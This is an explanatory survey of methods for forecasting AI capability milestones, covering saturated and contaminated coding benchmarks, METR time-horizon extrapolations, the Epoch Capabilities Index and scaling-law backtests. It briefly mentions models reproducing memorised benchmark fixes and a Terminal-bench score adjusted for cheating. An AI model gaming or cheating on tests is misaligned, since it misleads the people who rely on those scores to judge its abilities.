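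Contamination may explain part of this. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for some problems, which means those problems were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter from the project's release notes that the tests required but the problem description didn't mention. A model that scores 97% fails only 15 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI judged flawed. Either the auditors were too pessimistic about many of these problems, or the model had information that wasn't in the descriptions. The 90% forecast was right about the date, but by then the score was weaker evidence of programming ability than when Pimpale and colleagues chose it.

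OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after a second audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some of the flaws inflate scores, because weak tests let incomplete solutions pass.

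Extrapolating from the older benchmark would have underestimated the speed of that rise. During 2025 the record on SWE-bench Verified went from 71.7% to 80.9%, an increase of 0.51 in log-odds. At that pace, climbing from 23.3% to 80.3% would take about five years instead of eight months. When a benchmark goes out of use, a forecaster therefore cannot assume that log-odds on its successor will rise at the same rate.

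Revisions to a benchmark break the curve in a less obvious way, because scores from different versions may not belong on the same curve even if they share a name. Epoch AI notes that the makers of OSWorld, a test of computer use, changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and that a tenth of them rely on live data from the web. Google DeepMind compares Gemini 4 with its rivals on version 4.1 of Terminal-bench, a test of work at the command line, using accuracy adjusted for cheating.

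New benchmarks also tend to start with low scores by design. Finnveden observed in 2020 that many benchmark makers kept only the questions that an existing model got wrong, as in ANLI. This keeps tests difficult, but it makes the starting score depend on the weaknesses of one generation of models. If those weaknesses are easy to fix, scores rise quickly without a comparable rise in general ability. If they persist long after models have become useful for most work, a forecast based on near-perfect scores will date that usefulness too late.

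Even on a sound benchmark, accuracy near the maximum is a poor measure of how far a model has advanced. The commenter who reported Mythos Preview's 93.9% also converted scores on SWE-bench Verified into time horizons, using estimates of how long each problem takes a person. The 13-point rise from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview corresponded to an increase in time horizon from 6 hours to 34. The commenter distrusted these figures because the conversion depends on the benchmark's true maximum, which nobody knew.

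## Dates from task time horizons and capability indices

Many forecasters now use two measures that are derived from success on tasks but, unlike accuracy, have no upper limit. METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time, and the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has called METR's measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

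### From success rates to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon. Its 170 tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds, and the longest take up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals spent 2,529 hours attempting the tasks. The length of a task, t, is the geometric mean of the times of the successful human attempts, except for 21 tasks whose lengths the researchers estimated.

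Each AI agent attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve to the probability of success:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The constant β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon.

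A model with a two-hour horizon can have a chance of success far from 50% on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them, which is usually much shorter.

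The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. Setting p to 0.8 gives

h₈₀ = h·4^(−1/β)

In the 2025 data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) cites METR's 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, which is 5.5 times shorter than the model's 50% horizon. If the ratio is five, the same formula makes the 99% horizon about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short. A few broken tasks could also distort the result.

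### Extrapolating to a month of work

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. They trust this slope more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon together.

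They chose a month of work (167 hours) as their milestone, partly because new employees often start to be productive after about that long. The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030 (the paper's introduction gives the later end as mid-2031). The interval covers noise in the data and some choices of method, but not a change in the trend or a failure to generalise to real work, which they considered the larger uncertainties. If progress followed the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, the milestone would probably arrive in 2027, or even late 2026, but that estimate is based on only seven models.

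A forecaster can also start from the newest model, o3, instead of the fitted line. A one-month horizon is 91 times o3's, or 6.5 doublings. At 207 days per doubling, that takes 3.7 years and gives a date of December 2028, about half a year before the central estimate, because o3 was above the fitted line.

### Measurements since 2025

In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra forecast that it would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Five weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) calls the January forecast much too conservative, although the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and many of the human completion times for them were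 guesses.

In May METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on evidence from Anthropic.

METR extended its measurements that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. This is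 tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, had already given the same rate, up from threefold a year before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute.

If a work week is 40 hours, the outcome is at Cotra's 80th percentile. Extending the 207-day trend from o3 gives 13 hours for November 2026. A doubling time of 143 days, which Kwa and colleagues found for models from 2024, gives 31 hours. The comparison is approximate because METR changed its tasks in the meantime, but the trend based on fewer, more recent models came closer to the outcome.

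The table shows how the starting point, growth rate and required reliability change the date for month-long tasks. It assumes that the reported work week is a 50% horizon and that 80% horizons are one-fifth as long.

| Starting point | Doubling time | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 110 minutes, April 2025 | 207 days | December 2028 | April 2030 |
| o3, 110 minutes, April 2025 | 143 days | November 2027 | September 2028 |
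| GPT-6 Astra, 40 hours, November 2026 | 207 days | January 2028 | May 2029 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 40 hours, November 2026 | 3.6 months | July 2027 | March 2028 |

Requiring 80% success always adds 2.3 doublings. This delays the forecast date by 16 months at the original growth rate and about eight months at the latest rate, so the choice of reliability level shifts the date less when growth is faster.

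### A curve that levels off

The logistic curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's horizons in February 2026 has the form

h(d) = γ·σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, which here is 6 June 2025. The leading models on either side of that date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 92 and 110 minutes in the figures that tdo cites, so the ceiling must be between three and four hours. METR's estimate for o3 had changed since the original paper. METR published its measurement of Claude Opus 4.5, about five hours, two months before the paper appeared, but the newest model in the paper's data was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

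They also proposed a less pessimistic curve, which multiplies two technologies, the base model and its training in reasoning:

h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d))

Both b and r are logistic curves. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of several such curves with staggered inflection points grows roughly exponentially at first and levels off after the last inflection point. They estimated the inflection points at November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens.

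In November, the time horizon was a work week and still doubling every few months, which is evidence against a plateau at that time. The idea behind the curve could still be right, because a new technology could add another factor to the product. Ge and colleagues say that exponential growth will continue only if breakthroughs do, and that they cannot tell from their data whether another one is coming.

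METR generally responds to proposals for a logistic fit by saying that growth in the time horizon shows no sign of slowing. It adds that the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small changes in early data can produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason to distrust the estimated ceiling, but not to rule out a later slowdown.

### Whether every doubling is equally hard

An exponential forecast treats the step from a week to a month like any other fourfold step. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's logistic curve assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, f, shared by all the systems:

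ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·f(log t)

where α is the system's ability. In the fuller version of their model, tasks of the same length can also differ in difficulty.

The fitted f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. On tasks left out of the fit, the new curves predicted success better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for those systems fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the two methods give nearly the same estimates.

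Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth. Their result matters for forecasts because a steady rise in ability gives a constant doubling time only where f is straight. The horizon grows faster where f is flatter and more slowly where it is steeper. If f were 20% steeper for tasks longer than 30 hours, the doubling time there would be 20% longer even if ability kept rising at the same rate. They see no reason to assume that f stays straight for longer tasks.

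They also found that, after rescaling, their estimates of ability, α, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons do. METR's graph may therefore show general ability on its tasks more accurately than it shows time horizons in hours.

The human task times add further uncertainty. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats these times. Each variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the latest growth rate, that factor corresponds to about four months of progress. The doubling time could also change if stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks,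 which ErnestScribbler could not test.

Another criticism is that few tasks support each part of the curve. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that leading models reached in 2025. The tasks' topics are public, so a developer could inflate its model's horizon, perhaps unintentionally, by training on similar tasks.

### Work outside the test suite

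METR's times come from contractors who are new to each project. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems than its maintainers. The agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. Measuring in maintainers' time would therefore shorten the horizons by a similar factor. At 207 days per doubling, a milestone would arrive 1.3 to 2.4 years later.

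Agents also did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those in a changing environment, than on less messy tasks of the same length. Performance on both improved at a similar rate, so messiness might delay a milestone without slowing the trend. But METR's November update found larger gaps on tasks that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

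Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Each gap is just over five doublings, a lag of about a year and a half if the internal horizons grow at the latest rate. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October. Employees' familiarity with their own work may explain part of the gap. The extrapolated figures were also inferred from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measured by METR.

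### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The index avoids human times altogether. It uses *item-response theory*, a method that test designers use to compare people who answered different questions. In the version for whole benchmarks, model m's expected score on benchmark b is

σ(a_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a_b determines how steeply scores rise with capability. The fit estimates all three from a results table with many missing entries.

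Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0, a hard one has difficulty 3.5, and both have a slope of 1. A model with capability 2 scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 18% on the hard one. A model with capability 4 scores 98% and 62%. The same two-unit gain in capability adds 10 points on the easy benchmark and 44 on the hard one. Once models like these have taken both benchmarks, the fit can estimate the capability of a new model that has taken only the hard one. The index can therefore outlast any single benchmark, provided that new benchmarks share enough models with old ones.

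The scale's numbers are a convention, since shifting or stretching the scale would fit the data equally well. GPT-5 is assigned a score of 150 (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026, *Frontier Lag*). Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, that rate gives about 168 for November 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 and the previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra, at 169. The new record is more than five months ahead of the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied it, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

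Forecasting with the index requires choosing a score as the milestone. At 14 points a year, the record would rise from 174 to 200 by September 2028. At 19 points a year, the rate implied by the scores of GPT-5 and Fable 5.2, it would reach 200 in March 2028. But a score of 200 has no meaning outside the index, much as a loss of 1.80 has none outside text prediction. Hong tested both leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the organisation's standard for an employee.

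A single score also hides differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, a gap equal to five months of progress at the long-run rate. Lee put the model's overall score at 166, three points below the figure in the November newsletter. An overall score can shift like this without any change to the model, because each new result affects the fit for the whole table.

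Converting index scores into time horizons makes them meaningful, but the conversion is imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, almost the same as GPT-5, yet its measured horizon was about five hours, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Horizons take four months to grow by that much at the latest growth rate and nearly eight at the original one.

The recent acceleration can also be interpreted in more than one way. Epoch AI found faster progress on three metrics but noted that these metrics concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic models on a similar index, using different subsets of models. A jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, matched the data quite well. A jump alone brings every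 later milestone forward by the same amount of time, whereas the steeper slope cuts every remaining wait by 39%.

### The missing link to compute

Both trends are fitted against calendar time, so we cannot use them to predict what would happen if growth in compute slowed. That requires a curve relating compute to time horizon. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) tried to build a forecast from public records but found too few systems with measurements of both compute and time horizon.

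Costa's audit covers 62 systems up to August 2026. Training compute estimates exist for 43 of them, including all 35 open-weight models but only 8 of the 27 closed ones. METR time horizons exist for 26, all closed. Only 7 systems have both.

The seven points come from a narrow period in which algorithms, data and the amount of computation used to answer questions were also changing, so a line fitted to them could not separate the effect of training compute from the effects of those changes. The compute estimates are also not missing at random. None of the closed models from 2026 in the audit has one, and these are the models from which a forecaster would want to extrapolate.

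The horizon scale itself has also changed. When it released a revised suite called Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, METR (2026) acknowledged that the new tasks slightly changed the quantity it was estimating. Costa compared the horizons of seven systems measured on both suites and fitted

log₂(new horizon) = a + b·log₂(old horizon)

If the new suite had only multiplied every horizon by a constant, b would be 1. The estimate is 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A doubling on the old suite therefore corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, and a doubling time of 7 months becomes 5.8 months without any change in the models. Across the interval, the new doubling time ranges from 5.0 to 6.9 months. Even 5.0 months is well above 3.6, so this revision alone does not explain the recent acceleration. The November update changed the tasks again.

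Seven systems are also too few to estimate the link precisely. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 systems. The fit treats the old horizons as exact, but random errors in them would tend to flatten the line, so the true slope could be steeper.

Costa chose the 62 systems for the analysis and does not claim that they cover every model. None of the open-weight models in this sample has a horizon, but METR's own log lists measurements of three such models (DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss-120b). Those measurements may use only the older suite. A larger dataset could contain more than seven systems with both measurements, but most of the additions would be models behind the frontier. Developers know the compute of their own models and could fit the curve privately.

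## Training experiments on predicting accuracy

Researchers who train their own models know how much compute each one used and can keep the architecture and training data the same throughout. They can therefore run a backtest, fitting a curve to the models that used less compute and checking how well it predicts the ones that used more.

### The two-stage recipes of 2024

Several groups published two-stage recipes in 2024, each with a different link function. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, used an exponential link from held-out loss L to the error rate averaged over a set of benchmarks:

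error = ε − k·e^(−cL)

Here ε is the error rate of a model with very high loss, and k and c are fitted constants. The formula, fitted to experiments that took a twentieth of the compute, predicted the average error of two models, one with 6.9 billion parameters. A later re-analysis found that many of the individual tasks scale irregularly, which the average hides.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) used an S-shaped link function to predict the 405-billion-parameter model's score on ARC Challenge, the harder of the ARC science tests. The forecast spanned four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly too low. Meta fitted the link function partly to its older Llama 2 models, which were much larger than the test models, so the function did not have to extrapolate as far as the full forecast.

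In *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) fitted a straight line only to models that scored above chance. Using models of up to 3 billion parameters, they predicted the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 5% and those of a 13-billion-parameter model to within 10%. Their method was much more accurate than the direct fit they compared it with.

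*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaced general loss with the model's loss on each benchmark's correct answers, then converted that loss to accuracy with a logistic curve. The small models used 1% as much compute as the two target models. The predictions were within two points of the actual accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks, but missed by an average of 6.9 points on four others, which often had noisier scores.

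### A direct fit to 130 training runs

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, reached the opposite conclusion from Chen and colleagues about direct fits. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on as many as 350 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. The main comparison used 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted each curve to runs of 3×10¹⁸ to 6×10²¹ FLOP, then predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute.

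One candidate was their own direct power law. Another was the broken power law, which Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* for trends that change partway. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and a broken power law joins several straight lines with smooth bends. With one bend, the formula for accuracy is

Q = a + b·C^(−c₀)·(1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

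When compute C is far below d, the bracket is close to 1, so Q − a follows a power law with exponent −c₀. When C is far above d, the exponent is −(c₀ + c₁). The constant f controls how gradual the bend is. This formula has six constants and the direct law has two, so it can fit many more curve shapes. However, c₁ can't be estimated from runs well below the bend.

The other two candidates were two-stage fits that used negative log-likelihood as the proxy, one with a linear link and the other with a logistic link.

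| Curve | Mean relative error, larger models | Mean absolute error, larger models | Typical error on the fitted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct power law | 2.0% | 1.5 points | 1.1 points |
| Broken power law | 2.7% | 2.0 points | 0.7 points |
| Two-stage, logistic link | 6.4% | 4.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Two-stage, straight-line link | 6.7% | 4.4 points | 2.3 points |

On the invented benchmark used earlier to compare curves, a tenfold increase in compute added 10.3 points and took 17 months. At that rate, an error of 1.5 points moves a forecast date by two and a half months, and an error of 4.7 points moves it by eight.

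The relative errors of the direct fits match their averages over only five multiple-choice benchmarks. Over all twelve benchmarks, the direct power law has a mean relative error of 4.7% and the broken power law 5.0%, and each is more accurate on six. Both had their largest absolute errors on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, where the power law missed by 5.6 points and the broken power law by 8.1. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer one direct curve to the other. The gap between direct and two-stage fits is much larger, but it varies so much between benchmarks that a few of them may account for most of it.

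Curves that fitted the smaller models closely did not reliably predict the accuracy of the larger ones. On ARC Challenge, the logistic two-stage curve fitted the smaller models better than the broken power law did, but predicted the larger models worse. Krajewski and colleagues write that two-stage curves often fitted the smaller models better, but in the table the direct curves did better on average for both the smaller and the larger models.

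The test also covers only a short extrapolation. If compute grows fivefold a year, a 6.7-fold increase takes 14 months. That may be enough for a developer planning its next model, but many milestone forecasts look several years ahead.

Krajewski and colleagues also adapted the direct law to models with other ratios of tokens to parameters:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

This has the form of the Chinchilla law without the irreducible term. In tests on runs that either exceeded 6×10²¹ FLOP or used 160 tokens per parameter, its predictions were off by 1.8 points on average. For models trained on C4, a collection of web text, the original direct law still fitted eight benchmarks well, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. A direct curve therefore applies to one mixture of training data, and a forecaster who extends it assumes that developers will keep using a similar mixture.

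### Compounding error

Krajewski and colleagues blame compounding error for the two-stage results. If the loss forecast is off by δL and the link function g is off by δg at that loss, the accuracy forecast is off by roughly

δQ ≈ g′(L)·δL + δg

In the link from the earlier example, the log-odds of a correct answer rise by 0.15 for each 0.01 drop in loss. At 80% accuracy, a loss forecast that is 0.01 too low therefore makes the accuracy forecast about 2.4 points too high. If the link itself also overestimates accuracy by two points there, the total error is about 4.4 points. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so a two-stage forecast can also be right by luck.

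First-stage errors can be far larger than 0.01. *Meta Models* (2026) tests loss predictions on Delphi, a public series of language models that share one training recipe. A Chinchilla law fitted to 81 runs of up to 3×10²⁰ FLOP missed the loss of seven larger runs by 0.149 nats on average. The largest of these used 333 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit, equivalent to 3.6 years of compute growth. With the link above, an error of that size would turn a true accuracy of 80% into a forecast of 97% or 30%, depending on the error's direction.

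Other methods for the first stage were more accurate. The Delphi team's own forecast was off by 0.018 nats. A neural network that used each run's settings to correct the Chinchilla law was off by 0.009 on average, but by 0.032 on the largest run. When the network worked without the Chinchilla law, its average error rose to 0.053, so the law was still useful despite its poor predictions.

Compounding cannot be the whole explanation, because link functions also mispredict accuracy when the loss is known. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) supplied a logistic link function with each model's true later loss, which removes the first-stage error. The link's accuracy predictions were still off by 3.6 points on average over 66 tasks. The test was demanding, because they fitted one curve per task to models trained on 24 different datasets and then tested it on other model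 families. A developer who uses only one dataset should get smaller errors.

### The compute threshold

Every benchmark also has a level of compute below which models are too weak to provide useful data. Krajewski and colleagues found that fits could be brittle below this level, and discarded runs that scored less than five points above chance.

The reason is the correction for chance. On a four-option test with 1,000 questions, a model that scores 26% has a corrected accuracy of 1.3%, with a standard error of 1.8 points. The true value could easily be zero, which would make −log Q′ infinite. A model that scores 30% has a corrected accuracy of 6.7%, and one standard error either way puts −log Q′ between 2.5 and 3.1, which is still imprecise but usable for fitting a curve.

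The threshold is higher for harder tasks, so the most distant milestones tend to have the fewest usable models. When Krajewski and colleagues varied the compute limit for the fit, the direct laws stayed relatively stable and the two-stage fits often had larger errors.

### Badly tuned small models

Forecasts based on small models can also be wrong because researchers trained those models badly. Before training, a developer chooses *hyperparameters*, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters. A poor choice leaves the model with a higher loss than it could have reached with the same size and data. Lourie and colleagues measured how much this matters by fitting loss laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and testing the laws on models of up to 268 million.

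With only 4 hyperparameter configurations at each scale, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the points were still too noisy for a reliable estimate, and with 64 the law was visible but extrapolated poorly. Only 256 configurations gave an accurate law. The method of counting parameters made little difference by comparison. Lowering the learning rate during training cut the squared error on the largest models by 98%, but the law was recognisable even without this step.

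Small models need the most tuning. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The chance that at least one of four random configurations gets that close is therefore 28% for the smaller model and 73% for the larger one. A study that tries the same small number of configurations at every size will tend to underestimate its smallest models. This exaggerates the benefit of scale, so the forecast loss is too low and the milestone date too early.

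If a forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithm of the reducible loss at four equally spaced scales and extends it two steps past the largest, the forecast log loss is a weighted sum of the four measured log losses. The weights are −0.8, −0.1, 0.6 and 1.3, from the smallest scale to the largest. If poor tuning raises the smallest model's reducible loss by 10%, the forecast reducible loss falls by about 7%, even if the larger models' losses don't change.

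Lourie and colleagues estimate that the tuning error at a given scale shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where M is the number of random attempts and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. Doubling the attempts cuts the error by 29% if γ is 4 and by 75% if γ is 1. They found that γ falls to about one as models grow. Small models need more attempts, but 65,536 runs with 4 million parameters take only as much compute as a single run with a billion.

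With thorough tuning, their loss laws extrapolated well to models about eight times larger than any in the fit, trained with about 60 times as much compute. In longer extrapolations, the forecast depends mainly on the unstable estimates of irreducible loss described earlier, and tuning the same small models more carefully does not make those estimates stable.

### Stability under refitting

A forecaster can check whether a fitted curve is stable by refitting it as larger models become available. If its constants keep changing, so will the forecast dates. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, ran this check on GSM8K with Pythia, a public family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They fitted each law to models below a compute limit, predicted the score of the largest Pythia model (trained with about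 2×10²² FLOP), then raised the limit and repeated the process.

Schaeffer and colleagues compared three predictors of *pass-at-k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. One predictor was the probability p that a model assigns to a written reference solution.

| Predictor | Law for −log(pass-at-k) | Constants stable over |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute C | E + A/C^a | last 1.5–2.5 orders of magnitude |
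| Parameters N and tokens D | E + A/N^a + B/D^b | last 1.5–2.5 orders of magnitude |
| Probability p of the reference solution | E + A·(−log p)^a | last 5 orders of magnitude |

At fivefold annual growth, two orders of magnitude take 2.9 years and five take 7.2, so the last law seems much better suited to long forecasts. Schaeffer and colleagues regard it as a robust signal for that purpose. But it predicted the target about as accurately as the other laws, slightly better for small k and slightly worse for large k. It is also only a link function, so a forecaster would first have to predict p for a model that does not exist yet, and the link's stability does not make that easier.

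The law based on parameters and tokens fit the smaller models more closely than the compute law did, but it did not predict the target significantly better. The distance in compute between the fitted models and the target mattered more for forecasting than the choice of law. With k of 1 or 100, the compute law was reliable only if the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. With k of 10,000, the fit had to include models within about 1.5 orders of magnitude.

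Even then, the relative error in −log(pass-at-k) levelled off at about 10% for both k = 1 and k = 100. If the true pass rate is 5%, an error of this size means a forecast of either 3.7% or 6.7%.

Changing k also changes the shape of the curve. As k grows, the exponent a in the compute law rises from about 0.12 to 0.38. The irreducible term E is about 2 for a single attempt and falls to zero by about 100 attempts. Taken literally, an E of 2 means that no amount of compute would raise single-attempt accuracy above e^(−2), or 14%. Delphi's largest model scores 25.9%, so the ceiling reflects the Pythia models and the fit rather than the benchmark. A forecaster who defines the milestone as success within 100 attempts would avoid the ceiling, but would be forecasting an easier achievement.

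These results come from one model family and 128 GSM8K problems, so the distances may not carry over to other tasks.

### Predictors trained on other models

Hu and colleagues proposed dropping the formula. They trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, on the histories of 144 training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. NeuNeu predicts accuracy later in a run from the accuracies in the first part and the probabilities that the model being trained assigned to 256,000 individual tokens.

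After the first 20% of a run, NeuNeu predicted the rest with an average error of 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for the logistic link. A broken power law that also received the true later loss did worse than NeuNeu too. On Pythia and on a 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, both formulas had about four times the error they had on new runs similar to the training data. NeuNeu was even slightly more accurate on 13 tasks that the researchers had left out of its training. Its 80% uncertainty intervals contained 77.6% of the results.

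A version of the network that used earlier accuracies but no loss data achieved about 90% of the reduction in error, and adding individual token probabilities achieved the rest. Adding the average loss instead did not help. In this setting, a model's earlier accuracies on a task predicted its later scores better than its loss did, but this is useful to a forecaster only if the model already scores above chance.

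The test covers classification tasks. Going from 20% of a run to the end is only a fivefold increase in compute, or one year of compute growth. NeuNeu also predicts the rest of a run that has already started, whereas milestone forecasts concern models that nobody has begun to train.

### Proxies from expert solutions

A model that cannot solve a problem may still predict the steps of a good solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, use this to build task-specific proxies. They run a model over a solution written by an expert, human or AI, and record statistics at each token, such as whether the expert's token is among the model's top five predictions. Ten statistics and eight ways of weighting the tokens give 80 proxies. For each benchmark, they choose the proxy that extrapolates best within the early part of the training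 run.

They tested the method on saved copies of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, from different points in its training. They used the first 80,000 steps to predict accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times further into training. The average error was 2.4 points with the expert-solution proxy, 5.9 with held-out loss and 5.5 with compute. On HellaSwag, the commonsense test, all three fitted the first 80,000 steps well, but the loss-based prediction for 1.4 million steps was off by 9 points and the proxy-based prediction by 0.3.

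The new proxy was the most accurate predictor on only five of the ten benchmarks. Its prediction was off by 6.9 points on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, where the compute fit was almost exact. On ARC Easy it was off by 4.9 points, compared with 0.1 for the prediction from loss.

Patel and colleagues developed the proxies for hard reasoning tasks, but on those tasks they used them to rank models rather than to forecast accuracy. Across 18 existing models and six difficult benchmarks, a combination of proxies had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true scores, compared with 0.36 for held-out loss. They also showed that the proxies improve smoothly on these benchmarks over about four times the compute. Predicting the date of a reasoning milestone would still require linking the proxy to accuracy, and forecasts of accuracy from the proxies have been tested only on easier tasks and a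 single model.

### Hinted benchmarks

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make hard benchmarks usable by giving small models help. They show the model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. They also tried *logit mixing*, in which a stronger teacher model influences the choice of each token. The hint level H measures the amount of help, and H = 0 is the original benchmark.

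Without hints, Delphi models score close to zero on GSM8K until about 10²² FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9×10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scores above 7%. Accuracy rises smoothly with both compute and help, so van Adrichem and colleagues fit one law to both:

Q = max(F, B + (A − B)·σ(b₁·log₁₀C + b₂H + b₃))

F is the score of models too weak to make progress, A and B are the upper and lower limits of the S-shaped curve σ, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ are fitted constants. One extra unit of help has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(b₂/b₁). To forecast scores on the original benchmark, the researchers set H to zero and C to the larger model's compute.

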